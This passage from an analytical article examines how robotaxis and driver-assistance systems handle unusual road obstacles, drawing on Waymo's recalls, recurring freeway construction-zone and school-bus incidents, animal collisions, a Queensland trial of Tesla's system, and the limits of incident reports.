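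Single-vehicle crashes are the most relevant type here because they include driving into fixed objects. Waymo had two that caused an injury, compared with 72 expected from human drivers. The gap shows that robotaxis seldom hurt anyone by driving into things, but not that they handle strange obstacles better than humans do, because speeding and alcohol cause many human crashes of this type. Robotaxis also don't seem to have more rear-end crashes, which needless braking could cause. Waymo had 88 that caused an injury, compared with 169 expected.

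Waymo argues that its crash rates couldn't be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people handle. This is a good argument about situations where a failure usually causes a crash. But a car can drive past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane many times without hitting anyone, and these mistakes don't affect the crash rate. The crash-rate comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had much of its trouble in 2026.

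### Seven recalls

Since June 2024, Waymo has issued at least seven recalls of its robotaxis over things in the road or situations that the cars handled badly. In a recall, the company usually updates the cars' software or limits where they drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Trigger | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit chains and gates 16 times | New software |
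| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove past | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but kept going | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix in development |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times | New software, better information about closures, more remote help |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | No freeway driving; final fix in development |
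| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car lost sight of the officer who had stopped it, moved off and crashed | New software |

The number of vehicles recalled includes every one that ran the faulty software, whether or not it made the mistake. The first recall covered the whole driverless fleet after a single collision.

That collision happened in May 2024, when an empty robotaxi pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a crash required four conditions. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge mapped between it and the drivable surface. It was in the car's path. Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away. The software had also given the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.

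The crash shows the danger of letting a car ignore objects it classifies as harmless. The robotaxi had lidar and had detected the pole, but its software underestimated the damage a collision would cause.

The collisions with chains and gates may have involved a failure to detect, a failure to respond, or some of each. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded". NHTSA had found seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo had already identified the problem when the investigation began, and it finished updating the fleet in December 2024, more than four months before the recall. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely, but does not say it eliminated them.

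In April 2026 an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit came to water too deep to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected potentially impassable water but only slowed down. The car had enough information to justify stopping, so detection wasn't the main failure.

The school bus recall involved a rule against holding up buses that Waymo had programmed into its cars. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule was older, but the problem appeared only with the August release. This supports Koopman's warning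 that an update can invalidate earlier experience, because millions of safe miles with the old software could not have revealed the fault.

In the May 2026 crash, the robotaxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which cites Waymo's filing, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A person would remember the instruction after losing sight of the officer. Uber's software made a similar mistake in 2018 when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

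Poles, school buses, police officers and roadworks are all familiar, and Waymo's engineers had surely prepared for them all. In most of these cases, the car failed because of how several familiar things combined, or because it gave one rule priority over another. This fits Koopman's argument that many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things much better than it fits the idea of a car failing because it meets an unfamiliar object, such as a kangaroo.

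### Problems that came back

Waymo can correct a fault across thousands of cars within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. This is probably the best reason to think brittleness is manageable. But in 2026 three kinds of failure continued after Waymo had acted on them.

Waymo finished updating its cars to handle school buses on 17 November 2025 and said they now did better than human drivers. Austin's school district then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations over school buses since March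 2026, so later changes may have helped.

Human drivers also handle stopped school buses poorly. In the January 2026 case in Austin, where a remote assistant gave the wrong answer, the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) found that five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the robotaxi did.

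The flood restrictions were also not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that one car in Atlanta had to be recovered and that water held up a handful of others. Limiting where a car drives protects it only if someone can predict where the water will be, which is hard with flash floods.

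Construction zones caused the most persistent trouble. In April 2026, six robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway works. On one day in May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the works, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

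Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in June. In early November, three robotaxis entered active roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

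Waymo said in May that its cars passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they would have passed about 400,000 in those 40 days, with one closed-lane incident for every 36,000. Most of the zones were probably on ordinary streets, though, so the rate on freeways must have been higher. There is no comparable figure for human drivers.

These mistakes also tend to recur. All the cars run the same software, so a layout of cones that misleads one may mislead every robotaxi that passes until someone notices. A human driver may make a worse mistake, but the next driver usually won't make the same one.

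NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA is also studying nine crashes involving Tesla's supervised driving system, in which a human driver must stay ready to take over. According to OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00*, the issue is whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and warns the driver in time. If it doesn't, it lacks the ability to recognise its own limits, which Koopman considers essential.

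### Cats, dogs and a duck

Collisions with animals are weak evidence about unfamiliar obstacles, though they get a lot of attention. In autumn 2025 a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. Soon afterwards another Waymo hit a small dog, whose owners had it put down because they couldn't afford the treatment. Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren* reports that Waymo said the animals had appeared suddenly and from difficult angles, and that people disagree about whether a human driver would have avoided them.

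In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin hit a dog that had run into the road. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), Tesla told NHTSA that the dog ran off, apparently unhurt.

A duck's death in Austin in 2026 is harder to attribute to bad luck. A resident said that a self-driving car from Avride, with a person in the driver's seat, ran over the duck without slowing. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Avride began an investigation and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around a nearby lake. The car may have failed to detect the duck, or detected it and classified it as too small to brake for. Human drivers sometimes choose not to brake for small animals too, and braking hard for one can be dangerous in traffic.

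On 3 October 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 p.m. instead of 10. He said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, and that Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). The service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025, but Tesla cut its hours in August 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk reconnaît que les Robotaxis Tesla voient mal certains animaux*.

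The difficulty Musk described with a grey kitten is contrast. Kittens are probably familiar to the system, since Tesla's cameras have presumably recorded a great many cats. More pictures of kittens would help only if the cameras had captured enough light to show them. Lidar would help in the dark, but the car that killed KitKat had it. Musk gave no figures on how often Tesla's cars miss animals.

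### The Queensland trial

Zheng, a professor at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues tested the supervised system in Australia, far from where its makers developed it. They drove a Tesla Model Y with the system every day for more than 100 days and recorded over 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation. The car often drove smoothly and precisely, but it never completed a trip without intervention.

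At one small bridge, the car weaved from side to side almost every time. In school zones with time-limited speed limits, the driver had to intervene more than 90% of the time. Once the car obeyed such a limit in the evening, long after school had finished. At a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the car ahead had stopped and the Tesla might have stopped on the tracks. The system also had trouble with merging lanes, complex roundabouts and steep streets full of parked cars, and it mistook people on e-scooters for pedestrians.

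Zheng concludes that most of these were everyday situations, and that governments and carmakers should fix them first. This strongly challenges the emphasis on the long tail of rare situations. If a car fails at the same bridge every day, its makers can find the problem without a theory of unforeseen events.

But a situation can be common on Queensland's roads and rare in the system's training data. Tesla developed the system mainly in the United States, where merging rules, signs and road layouts differ. If most of its training data came from there, some of Zheng's everyday events were also outside the training distribution. That wouldn't explain all of them, since America also has school zones and railway crossings. Zheng's article doesn't give the distance driven or the number of events of each kind, so we can't calculate how much each problem contributed.

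Tesla reports much better results. In an October 2026 submission, it told the Australian Senate that drivers in Australia and New Zealand had covered more than 160 million kilometres with its driving system on since September 2025. It said that Teslas using the system had 40% fewer collisions, 90% less hard braking and 86% less hard acceleration than Teslas driven without it. Tesla Mag notes that Tesla didn't explain in the submission which period these comparisons cover or how it counted collisions. Tesla was asking for a trial of driverless cars in 2027 and for the law permitting them to take effect earlier.

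The missing method matters because people choose when to use the system. Suppose there is one collision per million kilometres on motorways and two on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If motorways make up 90% of the distance driven with the system on but only 20% of the distance driven with it off, the overall rates are 1.1 with it on and 1.8 with it off. The system would then appear to have 39% fewer collisions without making anyone safer. Tesla may have corrected for this, but it doesn't say so in the submission.

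The two accounts could both be true, because Zheng counted moments when a driver had to step in, while Tesla counted collisions that happened even with a driver present to prevent them. A system could need help five times a day and still rarely crash, as long as the driver keeps paying attention, which the operator in Uber's 2018 crash failed to do.

### Kangaroos again

Nine years after Volvo's tests, there seem to be no public figures on how well any current driving system handles kangaroos. Zheng's article doesn't mention animals, and Tesla's collision figures don't separate collisions with animals from other collisions.

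We could learn little from Tesla's total, as a rough calculation shows. Many collisions with kangaroos go unreported, but suppose Australian drivers hit 10,000 kangaroos a year. They drive roughly 250 billion kilometres a year, or 25 million for each kangaroo hit, so human drivers would hit about six in the distance Tesla reports. A system that was 50% worse would hit about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also depend heavily on where and when people used the system, because kangaroos are mostly a danger on country roads around dawn and dusk.

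Engineers could learn more from recordings of every kangaroo that came near a car, including those the car avoided. For each one, they could check when the system detected the animal, where the system located the animal during a hop, and whether the car or the driver braked first.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports rarely include the cause of a failure. NHTSA's recall form has a space for it, but Waymo left that space empty or marked it as not reported in the five reports from June 2024 to July 2026. Other parts of the forms are sometimes informative, as with the school buses, but "failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean several things. The network might have relied on a shortcut, such as looking for a sign that was missing, or it might have detected the cones and given them too little weight. Engineers would fix these faults differently, and outsiders can't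 tell which occurred.

The reports also can't show whether a fix extends to similar obstacles. After its update, a Waymo car may recognise chains because it has learned to avoid anything stretched across its path, or because engineers added chains to a list. In the second case, it could still hit a rope. Collisions with chains could fall in either case, and a company has little reason to publish the tests that would distinguish the two.

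The reports also don't show how often a system coped with something new, because a robotaxi that slows down and drives around a sofa in its lane produces no crash report. Hitting 16 strange obstacles would be a very good record for Waymo's cars if they had met 10,000, but a poor one if they had met only 50. The cars record enough data to count these encounters, though someone would still have to decide which obstacles were strange.
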